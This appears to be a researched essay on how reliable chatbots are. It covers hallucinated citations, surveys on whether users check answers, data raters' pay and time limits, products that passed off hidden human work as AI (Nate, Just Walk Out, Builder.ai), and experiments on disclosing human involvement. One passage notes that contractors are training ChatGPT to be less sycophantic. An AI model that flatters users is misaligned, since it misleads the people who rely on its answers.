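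Scientific papers allow a better count, because researchers can check every reference by computer instead of waiting for a judge to notice. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025. That is 0.13% of all the references audited, and the share for 2025 alone was higher because not all of them dated from that year. The fraction is still small, but the number is far larger than anyone would find by counting scandals. Nobody knows how many more hallucinated citations researchers caught in their own papers before publication.

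### Why people report more checking than researchers see

About two-thirds of Pyae's respondents say they always verify facts. In the browsing records from *The Decision to Verify*, a similar share of participants (136 of 199, or 68%) looked something up on an ordinary website at least once, but only 41% of all participants did so for every question. The two studies covered different people, so the similar shares are a coincidence, but the browsing records show that many people who check sometimes don't check every time. People who say they always check may often mean that they are the kind of person who checks.

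The surveys also count people, while logs count conversations. Suppose a student asks a chatbot 50 questions a week, acts on ten of the answers and checks eight of those. She can truthfully agree that she double-checks information before acting on it, even though she leaves 84% of the answers unchecked. Many of the 40 answers she didn't act on may have been jokes, recipe ideas or first drafts that didn't need checking.

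People also use "checking" for things that researchers don't count, such as rereading an answer, comparing it with what they already know, or asking the chatbot if it is sure. Chat logs show only the last of these, and nothing done in another window. The AI Fluency Index found that users visibly questioned Claude's reasoning in about 16% of conversations, but they may have checked its answers much more often than that. Some respondents surely exaggerate as well, because careful habits sound better. To find out how much, researchers would need to survey people and record their browsing over the same weeks.

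Even honest survey answers about checking wouldn't show how many errors get through. In *The Decision to Verify*, visiting more websites wasn't associated with greater accuracy. The lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* could have said in a survey that he double-checked his cases, some of which didn't exist.

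## What data workers report about the models they train

Some people who work on chatbots tell their families not to use them. In the Guardian's *Meet the AI workers who tell their friends and family to stay away* (2025), about a dozen raters said they had seen too many errors and too much rushed work to trust the chatbots. One worker in the report, Krista Pawloski, checks AI-generated text, images and videos through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where companies post small paid tasks. She encourages people to ask a chatbot about a subject they know well, so that they can spot its mistakes.

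In *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, Bansal (2025) reports similar views from ten people who rated Google's AI products. Most avoided language models or used browser extensions to hide AI summaries, and many discouraged friends and family from using AI. By contrast, the people whom Tolsdorf and colleagues asked to look for a chatbot's faults came to trust it more. But they looked for faults in only a couple of conversations, while raters do it for months, often with guidelines on what counts as a fault.

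### Pay and waiting

For years the best-known case came from Kenya. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) described people at the outsourcing company Sama who took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour for labelling violent and sexual text so that ChatGPT would produce less of it. That work has ended, but many Kenyan data workers still make just a few dollars a day and have to sign strict non-disclosure agreements, according to *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026). Some have formed the Data Labelers Association to campaign for better pay and mental health care.

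In the Data Workers' Inquiry, 19 data workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany investigated their own workplaces with colleagues. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes some of their findings. In Nairobi, workers admitted taking dangerous drugs to cope with reviewing graphic violence every day. Alexis Chávez, in Venezuela, received his pay in gift cards and needed complicated exchanges to turn them into money.

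American data workers earn more, though not much by American standards. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study by AWU-CWA, a union that organises workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour, and the median week had 29 paid hours. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Someone on the median wage and hours who also waits three unpaid hours a week effectively earns $13.59 an hour, or $11.76 with eight hours of waiting. Google's raters at GlobalLogic, the contractor in Bansal's report, started at $16 an hour, or $21 for "super raters", some of whom have specialist knowledge.

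Low pay doesn't necessarily make the work worse. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, offering annotators a bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference to the errors they caught. The complaints about time and training are more relevant to whether a chatbot's answers are right.

### Fifteen minutes for 500 words

One of Google's raters told Bansal that she began with 30 minutes for each task. After about six months, she had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate an answer of around 500 words, sometimes more. Another rater, Rachael Sawyer, had 10 minutes. A worker in the union study had five minutes to decide whether a YouTube video broke the rules, though the video might last three hours. In that study, 69% of respondents had an expected time for each task, and more than half of them said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

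Workers also edit and rate text on subjects they don't understand. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer, had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer. She told Bansal that she pictured someone sitting in a car after a diagnosis, googling the text she was editing. Until December 2024, raters working on Gemini, Google's chatbot, could skip a request if they lacked the expertise to judge it. Google then told its contractors to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest.

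In the union study, 46% of respondents said that several times a week or more they get tasks for which they aren't adequately trained. This is a better figure than the 87% who, according to the study's summary, regularly get such tasks. The 87% seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never", and 37% of respondents answered "sometimes", which could mean once a month. The written instructions may be as much of a problem as the training. An AI fact checker in Florida described three or four revisions of the same instructions in quick succession, and guessed that bad instructions cause 75% of poor or unusable work.

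Some of the faults that raters report are company decisions. In April 2025, Google's raters received new guidelines that let a model repeat a racial slur the user had typed, but not produce one itself. Sawyer thought this loosened the rules, while Google said its hate speech policy hadn't changed. Either way, the rule isn't evidence of how well the model can answer a question.

### Experts who look for failures

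A newer market pays professionals much better. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more for programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists, whom companies such as Mercor and Surge recruit for AI developers. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who do this work for *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026). Many write rubrics, which are detailed checklists for judging the answer to a particular request. Others write an ideal answer or spell out the reasoning that leads to it. Developers often want only requests that their model can't yet handle, so the expert first has to find one, called a "stumper".

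Data workers can lose income quickly. Mercor ended a project in which thousands of people tagged Instagram videos for $21 an hour, then invited them to do the same job for $16. A retail expert's target time for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She switched off the software that tracked her work and asked two chatbots how to write a request they couldn't answer. Data companies forbid using chatbots this way because they sell human expertise. Mercor told Dzieza that its projects can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job.

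One of Dzieza's interviewees, who has a master's degree in linguistics, noticed in late 2025 that questions that stumped the model were getting harder to find. Whatever obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about, the model found the right papers. He had been submitting three or four rubrics a week and was now lucky to finish one. If he was trying as many requests as before, the model's failure rate on his questions had dropped by roughly 70%. Everyone else on the project had the same trouble, which suggests he hadn't simply run out of ideas, and the project soon ended. Because his job was to find failures, his account is unusually good evidence that the model had improved.

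### Strangers who read real conversations

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) revealed that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. Each contractor summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and criticises several answers from ChatGPT. Under the instructions, answers should be helpful, accurate, clear and "appropriately warm". Contractors are also training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop describing itself in human terms.

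The contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's earlier questions and possible location. OpenAI says it first runs conversations through a model that removes personal information, and acknowledges that the model can miss some. The news site 404 Media, which published Cox's report, asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't answer, but pointed to a help page after publication. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review for users who have switched on the relevant setting. Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats.

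Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote. This suggests that some of the public doesn't know about raters, which the surveys described earlier didn't cover. But the remark about contractors is one insider's guess, and users may know in general that companies review chats without thinking about it while they type.

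Raters who review real conversations can judge better than other raters how often ChatGPT makes mistakes in everyday use. Their ratings could provide a usable error rate if OpenAI picked the conversations at random and published the results.

### Which answers raters see

Most raters can't infer a chatbot's everyday error rate from the errors they see, because the developer gives them mostly hard requests. It learns little from requests that the chatbot already handles well. Suppose 5% of ordinary requests are hard, and the chatbot gets 40% of those wrong but only 1% of the easy ones. Its users then get a wrong answer about 3% of the time. The table shows what happens if hard requests make up 80% of a rater's tasks, and if she notices 60% of errors while an ordinary user notices 20%.

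| | Rater | User |
|---|---|---|
| Hard requests | 80% | 5% |
| Answers that are wrong | 32% | 3% |
| Errors noticed per 100 answers | 19 | 0.6 |

Both are misled about everyday use. The rater's experience suggests an error rate more than six times too high, and the user's suggests one about five times too low. So the rater can be right that her family trusts chatbots too much and still overestimate how often chatbots fail. The numbers are invented, but raters' accounts make this kind of selection very likely. The Google raters worked on a mixture of users' requests and artificial ones, and one said she occasionally had to stump the model. A worker in the union study had two hours to make an AI "break", and got no pay if it didn't.

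Raters often see two answers to each request, whereas users normally see one. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, at least one of the two will be wrong 19% of the time. Comparing the two answers also helps raters spot errors that users miss. If one answer dates a treaty to 1648 and the other to 1684, the rater can tell that at least one is wrong and knows to check, but a user who gets only the second answer has no such warning.

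Many of the answers also come from models that aren't public. After Google's AI Overviews advised someone to put glue on pizza in May 2024, one rater said his colleagues weren't very surprised, because they had seen "a lot of crazy stuff that probably doesn't go out to the public". Raters may not know which version they are rating or whether the company fixes a fault before release. An error in a test version shows what the developer still had to fix, but the public version may not repeat it.

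Raters can also be wrong about what counts as an error. A worker in the union study said that a model had recommended ginkgo, a herbal supplement, for tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements. She called this "completely false". But the American Academy of Neurology concluded in its 2013 guideline that ginkgo probably helps, based on research with hospital patients who had schizophrenia. The model may have overstated the benefit, and delaying medical care because of such advice would be dangerous, but a rater would have been wrong to mark the whole claim as false.

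### Who speaks to reporters

All ten raters Bansal interviewed had become disillusioned with their jobs. GlobalLogic's team of super raters had grown to almost 2,000 people, so a reporter could have found ten unhappy ones even if 95% of the team were content. The union researchers tested their survey on union members, then posted it on social media and shared it through worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to fill it in.

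The reports also share sources. Pawloski appears in both the Guardian's November report and the union study. Michael Geoffrey Asia, the main figure in Koebler's report from Nairobi, is one of the 19 authors in the Data Workers' Inquiry. Several articles with the same message may therefore draw on fewer independent witnesses than they seem to.

Other pressures keep critics quiet. Non-disclosure agreements stop many workers from describing what they do, and workers who complain may fear for their jobs. According to AFP, GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 people in September 2025, after several had complained about differences in pay. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* (2025) quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that the workers were employed by GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, "not Alphabet". We can't tell whether the public accounts are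 more or less negative than the average worker's opinion.

The Data Workers' Inquiry follows a tradition that Tech Policy Press traces to a questionnaire of about 100 questions that Karl Marx wrote for workers in 1880. The Inquiry goes further by letting workers choose the questions. This is a good way to discover problems an outsider wouldn't think to ask about, such as gift cards, but it can't show how common they are.

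Unions and Google also have an interest in what the public believes. A union can more easily argue for better pay if people think bad conditions make AI dangerous, while Google benefits if they think raters have little influence on its products. Bansal's newspaper saw a copy of the April guidelines, and Cox saw instruction guides and real prompts, so workers' accounts of their rules and deadlines are more reliable than their estimates of how good the finished models are.

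### What haste does to the data

Hurried ratings don't always do much damage. Say a company compares two versions of a chatbot, and careful raters would prefer the new one 60% of the time. If half of the raters are so rushed that they pick at random, the new version will win 55% of the comparisons. The company can still find out that the new version is better, but it needs about 400 comparisons to be as sure as it would have been with 100 from careful raters.

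As in the earlier example of three annotators, extra ratings don't cancel out mistakes that most raters share. Some working practices at GlobalLogic could spread such mistakes. Raters had to settle disagreements in meetings, and one said that the more domineering person bullied the other into changing their answer. Agreement reached that way is no evidence that the ratings are right. Andrew Lauzon, another rater, said that managers told raters to ask Gemini when they didn't know something, instead of spending an hour on their own research. If Gemini has a fact wrong, it is likely to repeat the mistake when a rater asks about it.

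Google told the Guardian that raters' judgements are one of many things it uses to measure how well its systems work, and that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Even if that is true, bad ratings could still do harm indirectly, because a company that uses them to compare versions might release the worse one. Several raters believe they are teaching Gemini, which conflicts with Google's reply, but they may not know how their work is used. One said of the work they handed in that they "had no idea where it was going".

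A contractor for Google wrote to the US Congress in May 2023 that the pace of work would make Bard, Gemini's predecessor, "faulty" and "dangerous". Bad answers did reach the public, including the advice about glue a year later, but nothing in Bansal's report connects that advice to a rushed rating. The testimony is good evidence that many people rate answers too quickly and outside their own field, but much weaker evidence of how much worse this makes a chatbot. To measure that, a developer could give raters either 15 or 30 minutes for the same tasks, train a model on each set of ratings, and compare the models' accuracy.

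### From many errors to "hype"

Some of the workers go further and say that AI itself is oversold. Sawyer objects that companies present it as "tech magic" when overworked and underpaid people built it. Adio Dinika, a researcher who studies data work, calls it "a pyramid scheme of human labor". A lot of human work does go into these models, but critics of the industry also credit that work for much of the models' quality. In an article republished by the AI Now Institute, the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni calls targeted human feedback the most important change behind the improvement from GPT-2's clumsy emails to GPT-4's convincing essays. If she is right, the raters' work is a reason to expect chatbots to be capable.

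Many of the workers don't seem to think AI is useless either. In the union study, 52% believed they were training it to replace other people's jobs, and 36% their own. This doesn't necessarily mean they think AI does the work well, since an employer may replace people with something worse. Tahlia Kirk, who writes for Google through the contractor Accenture, suspected that her clients would "rather have crappy quality without having to pay us".

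The number of errors that raters see can't settle what a model can do. The test is whether it succeeds on new problems without human help, and failures elsewhere don't undo a success. In November 2026, a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that experts have gone through the proof and understood it. Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, has also certified it. Fluent writing has no effect on Lean's check, so the model can't have succeeded by learning to impress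 its raters.

Chatbots still get simple things wrong. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots before the American midterm elections, in which 14% of the chatbots' answers in October about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The raters' accounts would have been more useful than the mathematicians' to a voter who relied on those answers. It is fair to call an advertisement "hype" if it promises dependable answers to everything, but the word doesn't fit the claim that the best models can do research-level mathematics. Most of the raters' testimony dates from 2025 and concerns models that developers have since replaced, including Gemini 1.0 to 2.5.

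Dzieza raises a harder problem for people who expect AI systems to be able to do almost any intellectual work soon. If they are right, it is odd that developers spend billions of dollars on checklists for one profession after another. The spending suggests that their models have gaps which they can't fill more cheaply. But developers also need good checklists to test a model, even one that could already do the job, because no software can check a marketing plan the way Lean checks a mathematical proof. And a model may apply what it learned from lawyers' checklists to other kinds of writing. The spending is therefore decent evidence that progress still depends on people, but only weak evidence that each new ability is limited to the task somebody paid for.

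### Following the raters' advice

People who take the raters' advice to stay away from chatbots miss the right answers as well as the wrong ones. That may matter little to someone with a good doctor and a patient accountant. But someone who could otherwise only guess will usually do worse without the chatbot, even if it makes as many mistakes as the raters fear.

Asking a chatbot about a subject you know well is better advice, but a chatbot that makes errors can easily pass a short test. If it gets 5% of questions about wound care wrong, a nurse who asks it ten has a 60% chance of seeing no errors. She would need to ask 45 to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one. If she picked the hardest questions she could think of, as the developers do, she would find errors sooner but learn less about how well the chatbot answers the questions her patients ask.

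## Human work sold as AI, and experiments that disclose it

A finished chatbot answers without the raters who taught and tested it, but in some other products, people secretly did the job that customers thought a machine was doing. The best-known early example is the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing figure that Wolfgang von Kempelen first exhibited around 1770. He opened its cabinet to show the clockwork, while a human player hid below the board and worked the figure by candlelight. Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People* puts several modern products in the same tradition of fauxtomation, or fake automation.

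### The shopping app Nate

Nate was an app for buying from online shops. When a user tapped "buy" on a pair of trainers, AI would supposedly pick the size, fill in the payment and delivery details and confirm the order. In April 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, sued the app's founder, Albert Saniger, and federal prosecutors charged him with fraud. He has pleaded not guilty, so the account below is the government's version.

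According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), Saniger raised over $42 million by telling investors that AI completed the purchases, when contract workers, mostly in the Philippines, were placing the orders by hand. In February 2020, an employee of an investment fund asked Saniger how often a human had to step in. He replied that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and over 99% of the time on the sites that mattered most to Nate's target customers. In June 2021, as investors were putting in about $34 million more, a Nate employee told him that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

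The fund's employee had also bought something through the app, and the purchase went through. The SEC says that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of investors whose orders they should complete quickly. But even without such tricks, a successful purchase would have been useless as evidence of AI. Suppose the employee thought there was an even chance that AI was placing the orders, and that working AI would complete 95% of test purchases while hidden staff would complete 98%. After one success, the chance that AI was responsible would be

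$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.98} = 49\%$$

A better test is one that people would fail, such as placing 5,000 orders in the same minute. Asking how often humans stepped in was also sensible, but the fund had to take Saniger's word for the answer.

Most of Nate's staff couldn't have corrected the CEO's claims about automation. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that he restricted access to the screen showing the automation rate and called the data a trade secret. It also says that he did try to build the product. He bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but it never completed purchases consistently. In late 2021 his engineers built bots, simpler programs that work only on particular websites, and these took over some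 orders.

In June 2022, a news report questioned Nate's use of AI. Saniger allegedly responded that Nate relied on people only for payment risks, data labelling, training and a few unusual purchases, according to *The First Real Test* (2026), a review of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. If the allegations are true, he was passing off the work people did to run the service as work done to train the AI. That excuse is easy to believe because nearly every AI company pays people to label data.

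The alleged victims in both cases are investors. They thought they were buying into a business that could grow without hiring, but a company that places orders by hand needs roughly twice the staff to handle twice the orders. Many shoppers presumably got their trainers, but they lost some privacy, since a worker who fills in an order by hand has to see the customer's name and address.

Nate closed in January 2023. As of June 2026, Quinn Emanuel described the case as the first of its kind heading for trial rather than settlement, and a conference in the criminal case was set for 5 November.

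### Amazon's Just Walk Out

Amazon's Just Walk Out system lets customers take what they want from a shop and leave without going to a till. It uses cameras and sensors to work out what to charge them. In 2023, the technology news site The Information reported that more than 1,000 people in India had trained the system and reviewed some of its sales by hand. According to Scientific American, the site's anonymous source said there were up to 700 reviews for every 1,000 sales. The story spread in April 2024, when news broke that Amazon was removing the system from its American Fresh grocery shops.

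Amazon (2024) disputed this account in a blog post, denying that the system relies on people watching remotely. It said that staff label shopping data to improve the software, but "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts". In Axios' *Amazon pushes back on perception of Just Walk Out* (2024), an Amazon executive acknowledged that a team of "way less than 1,000" people helps make sure receipts are accurate in "a small percentage of cases".

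Correcting a customer's receipt is part of running the system, even if the video isn't live, whereas labelling old video is part of training it. So by Amazon's own account, people do some of the work that a shopper would credit to the cameras. How much they do is disputed. Amazon told Scientific American that it couldn't disclose the numbers, and the figure of 700 comes from one unnamed person and may describe an earlier period.

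A system might be set to send a sale for review whenever its result was slightly uncertain, so even 700 reviews per 1,000 sales wouldn't mean that the software got 70% of them wrong. Suppose the software makes mistakes in 50 of 1,000 sales and sends 700 for review. Those 700 include 45 of the mistakes, and reviewers correct 40. Customers then see ten wrong receipts, an error rate of 1%, when the software alone would have a rate of 5%. The software in this example is quite good, but customers still think it makes only a fifth of the mistakes it does.

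Amazon has since decided to close its own Go and Fresh shops, saying it hadn't found the right economic model for expanding them. But in 2026 Amazon reported that Just Walk Out was running in over 360 locations owned by other companies, up from more than 140 in April 2024. The system evidently works well enough for those companies to buy it. Its growth doesn't show how many receipts people still correct, because Amazon could hire more reviewers as the service expands.

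### Builder.ai and a false exposure

Builder.ai sold software for making apps and websites, with an AI assistant called Natasha. When it went bankrupt in 2025, several news outlets reported that it had faked its AI with 700 engineers in India. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, repeated the story, then interviewed former employees and retracted it in *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"*.

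The former employees said about 15 engineers had built a real code generator on top of OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude. It planned a piece of code, wrote tests for it, generated the code and submitted it only if it passed. Builder.ai also had 500 to 1,000 outsourced developers in several countries, who made apps for customers, and this is probably where the figure of 700 came from. The Financial Times traced the claim that these developers had posed as AI to a post on X by a cryptocurrency enthusiast with no record of reporting.

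Former employees have reputations to protect, and some told the newsletter they worried about finding new jobs. But they gave details that would be hard to invent, and the company had advertised its human developers in 2021, when it had Natasha tell customers that "my network of geeks" would build their idea. Builder.ai was working on just over 500 apps in its last full year, which comes to one or two outsourced developers per app, so people clearly still did a lot of the work. A customer who skipped the small print might have overestimated the AI's share, but Builder.ai didn't hide its human workers as Nate did.

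The more serious accusations concern money. Builder.ai estimated its 2024 revenue at $220 million, then cut the estimate to about $55 million. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported in *Builder.ai Ex-CFO Subpoenaed in US for Auditor Communications* that American investigators wanted the former finance chief's messages to the company's auditor. Coyle and Rubenfeld (2026) report in *Builder.ai's UK founder faces fraud claim in India* that the founder is also accused there of receiving laundered funds. Misleading investors about sales would not mean that the company's software didn't work.

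False reports that humans are secretly doing an AI's work can also mislead people about AI. Ordinary language models could already write good code in 2024, but someone who believed the headlines would have concluded that generating code still took many engineers. A programmer who refused to try the models because of the story would have been relying on AI too little.

### What the cases say about hype

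If the allegations hold up, the Nate case shows that a founder can sell manual work as AI to professional investors for years. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, told Scientific American that some companies see the hidden people as an interim step while the automation improves. A founder who expects the AI to work soon may not think he is lying, but he will have more to hide if it doesn't.

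Companies can exaggerate their AI without using hidden workers, so looking for such workers won't expose every false claim. Quinn Emanuel describes two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, that paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 after the SEC found that they had advertised AI abilities they didn't have. Both settled without admitting or denying the findings. The head of an advertising company pleaded guilty after the SEC accused him of inventing results for a fraud detector.

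Reporters and regulators investigate products that look suspicious, and nobody has checked a random sample of AI products to find out how many depend on hidden workers.

### Why chatbots are different

The Pragmatic Engineer tried to design a system in which 700 developers pretend to be an AI. The first problem is that they would take 10 to 30 minutes to reply, and no customer would believe a machine was that slow. By 2024, the obvious way for the developers to work faster was to use a language model, so faking the AI had become harder than using one.

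Ordinary chatbots answer a huge number of people at once, within seconds. If a service received 100 million questions a day and a person needed ten minutes for each, answering them would take about two million people working eight-hour shifts. Anyone with a good enough computer can also run a conclusive test by downloading an openly available language model, disconnecting from the internet and asking it questions. The model still answers, even though nobody else can be typing.

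The Nate case is therefore almost no evidence about whether ChatGPT can explain a contract. It would be relevant to a service with slower replies. The start-up X.ai sold an automated assistant that arranged meetings by email, but Bloomberg reported in 2016 that people were reviewing almost all of the incoming messages. Slow replies gave customers no reason to be suspicious, since people don't expect an answer to an email within two seconds.

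Short chats with an invented character are also easy for people to fake. Michael Geoffrey Asia, the Kenyan data worker in Koebler's report, was paid to chat with strangers under invented identities. If a customer believes the character is an AI companion, this is run-time work and makes AI seem more human than it is. A customer who believes she is talking to a real person with that name and photograph is also deceived, but the deception doesn't affect what she thinks AI can do.

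### Stories about a machine's maker

Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested ideas related to disclosing human work, and have mostly found that people like a product more when they know about the humans behind it. Critics expect that knowledge to make people less impressed by AI.

In *Generating authenticity in automated work* (2022), Jago, Carroll and Lin ran five experiments on what makes a machine's work seem authentic. They described an invented AI called Cyrill, whose work ranged from designing graphics to helping doctors with X-rays. Some participants read that a famous computer scientist at Stanford had developed Cyrill with "a great deal of thought and effort", and saw a photograph of the supposed creator. Others read about a more human-like Cyrill. Beyer (2022) reports for Stanford's business school that the story about the creator produced the highest authenticity ratings,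 at 5.18 out of seven. It still did so when the researchers replaced Cyrill's name with "this AI".

Beyer doesn't give the other groups' scores, so we can't tell from the 5.18 how large the effect was. In the fourth study, just asking people to think about a machine's human origins made its work seem more authentic. In the fifth, participants looked at a painting by an algorithm. Those who also read a description of the artist behind it were willing to pay more for it and more likely to recommend it for an award. They were no more likely to think a university should hang it in its museum.

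The researchers deliberately left "authentic" undefined, so a participant could call Cyrill's reading of an X-ray authentic because it seemed sincere, original or true to its maker's intentions, without thinking it was correct. The story participants heard was also about as flattering as possible, since it described a pioneer who took great care rather than someone with 15 minutes to check 500 words on a subject she had never studied.

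### Advice with human input

*Giving AI a Human Touch* (2024) is more relevant to trust. Zhang, Tuk and Klesse studied AI coaches, programs that give people feedback on a skill, in five studies with 3,780 participants in total. In the first, which took place in a real course, the more students believed the coach contained human input, the more helpful they found its advice. Causation could run in either direction, since a student who gets a very useful comment may conclude that a person contributed to it.

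In the later studies, when the researchers emphasised the human input behind an AI's advice on photography, people found the advice more helpful than those in several comparison groups did. They also felt they understood the feedback better, which seems to explain the effect, as it disappeared when people felt they understood little. The studies averaged 756 participants. With two equal groups, an experiment of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, so the effect could be real and still quite small.

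People can feel they understand advice when they don't. A beginner who hears that experienced photographers helped to build the coach may picture a teacher looking at her photograph, and so find a vague comment about composition more sensible. Taking the comment seriously helps her if it is good, but she is also more likely to follow it if it is bad. The researchers measured how helpful the advice seemed, and photography has few answers that are simply wrong, so the studies don't show which of these happened.

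### When customers know that staff are involved

Companies also run customer-service chatbots that pass questions the software can't handle to employees, often without telling the customer. *More Than a Bot?* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2024) used a randomised field experiment with real customers and a controlled online experiment to test the effect of telling them. Customers who learned that employees were involved wrote in a style closer to the one they would use with a person, because they cared about the impression they made.

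Telling customers about the human work also created more of it. The chatbot handled messages written for a human reader less well, so it had to pass more of them on to employees. A company could use this as an excuse for not telling customers, though it could also improve the software or ask customers to keep their questions short.

This experiment is unusual in measuring what real customers did. It also concerns human work done while the system is running, which critics most object to hiding. But how people phrase a question isn't evidence of whether they believe the reply.

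### The "AI-made" label

Researchers have also tried the reverse, telling people that a machine made something. *Would you read a story written by a machine?* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 650 Americans read the first half of a short story by GPT-4. The researchers told half of them that AI had written it, and the rest that it was by the novelist Jason Brown, whose style the model had imitated. People who were told the truth rated the text lower, for example as more predictable and less authentic.

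The researchers then asked participants how much of their pay and time they would give up to read the ending, and the two groups offered about the same. People may say they value human writing, but Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025) quotes the researchers' conclusion that many "seem unwilling to put their money where their beliefs are". The label changed opinions but not behaviour, much like the warnings tested by Ibrahim and colleagues.

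Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) also found a persistent bias against creative work labelled as AI-made, and linked it to authenticity. The label may matter less for factual answers, perhaps because readers want a poem to express somebody's feelings but don't care who works out a train time. In Li and Aral's experiment, telling people that AI had *not* written a search answer hardly raised their trust.

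Despite this penalty, people sometimes falsely credit human work to AI. In 2024 the makers of a comedy special said that AI had learned to imitate the late comedian George Carlin. After his estate threatened to sue, one of them admitted through a spokesperson that a person had written the jokes. An AI label can evidently attract attention even if it lowers people's opinion of the work.

### Does disclosure deflate AI?

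All of these results make sense if people value human involvement, and so think better of work when told that a person contributed to it and worse when told that a machine made it. Critics who want people to trust AI less might then have more success labelling its output "AI" than telling people about its annotators.

But the experiments measured how much people like AI, so they don't refute the critics' claim, which is about how autonomous and capable it looks. Someone who learns about the people behind Cyrill could decide that it is less independent than she thought and still like its work better. To test the critics' claim about Nate, a researcher could tell half of the app's users that contractors place the orders, then ask all of them how well the software would manage alone. The users who were told would surely rate it lower, which would be a correct response to the information.

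How disclosing human work affects trust in a chatbot probably depends on which workers the company describes. Hearing about doctors would probably raise trust, while hearing about hurried workers who rate answers outside their own field might well lower it, and both descriptions could be true of the same product.

Higher acceptance can be good or bad, depending on how often the chatbot is right. Suppose a message about doctors raises the share of answers that users accept from 80% to 90%, for right and wrong answers alike. If the chatbot is right 95 times in 100, users accept 9.5 more right answers and 0.5 more wrong ones. If it is right 60 times in 100, they accept 6 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones. In medicine, the harm from those 4 wrong answers could outweigh the benefit of the 6 right ones.

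Ratings may also be a poor guide to what people do with advice. The American Marketing Association describes a meta-analysis which found that people generally prefer human advice when they have to decide whether to follow it, but rate AI's advice as equally good when they only evaluate it. For example, people were more likely to adopt a health plan if it came from a human, but rated AI's plans just as highly when they didn't have to act. A message about human input might therefore affect a patient choosing a treatment more than a volunteer filling in a rating scale.

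None of the experiments described here told chatbot users about raters and then counted the wrong answers they accepted. Such an experiment would not be difficult. One group would read that specialists had rated the chatbot's answers, another would read about the raters' deadlines, and a third would read nothing. Everyone would then get randomly chosen right and wrong answers. If each person saw only one wrong answer, the researchers would need about 330 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 75% to 65%. They would also have to count the right answers that people rejected.

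### Calls to disclose data work

A commentary in The Japan Times (2024) complained that Amazon's website credited Just Walk Out to "computer vision, sensor fusion and deep learning" without mentioning contractors. Researchers have asked for much fuller disclosure. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al.) proposed that every dataset come with answers to a standard list of questions, including who collected the data and how much they earned. For its 2023 transparency index, Stanford CRFM asked AI developers where their data workers lived, what they were paid and what instructions they received.

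These facts serve different purposes, and only some would help a user decide how far to rely on a product.

| What the company discloses | What it helps people judge |
|---|---|
| The share of orders, receipts or replies that people complete or correct | How well the software works alone |
| Raters' expertise, time limits and access to sources | How much their approval of an answer is worth |
| Who can see customers' messages, videos or addresses | Privacy |
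| Workers' pay, contracts and protection from disturbing material | Whether the company treats them fairly |

Fair treatment of workers is reason enough to publish their wages, even if the figures don't change how users respond to an answer. A chatbot's error rate on the user's own kind of question would be more useful than anything in the table for deciding how much to rely on it. The first row matters most for products like Just Walk Out, where the customer sees only the combined result of software and staff.

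Fraud law can punish people for giving false figures, such as the 93% to 97% that Saniger allegedly gave, and Quinn Emanuel advises companies to take particular care with numbers that others can check. The law does less about omissions. If a company promotes its deep learning on its website but doesn't mention the human reviewers, every sentence there may still be true.

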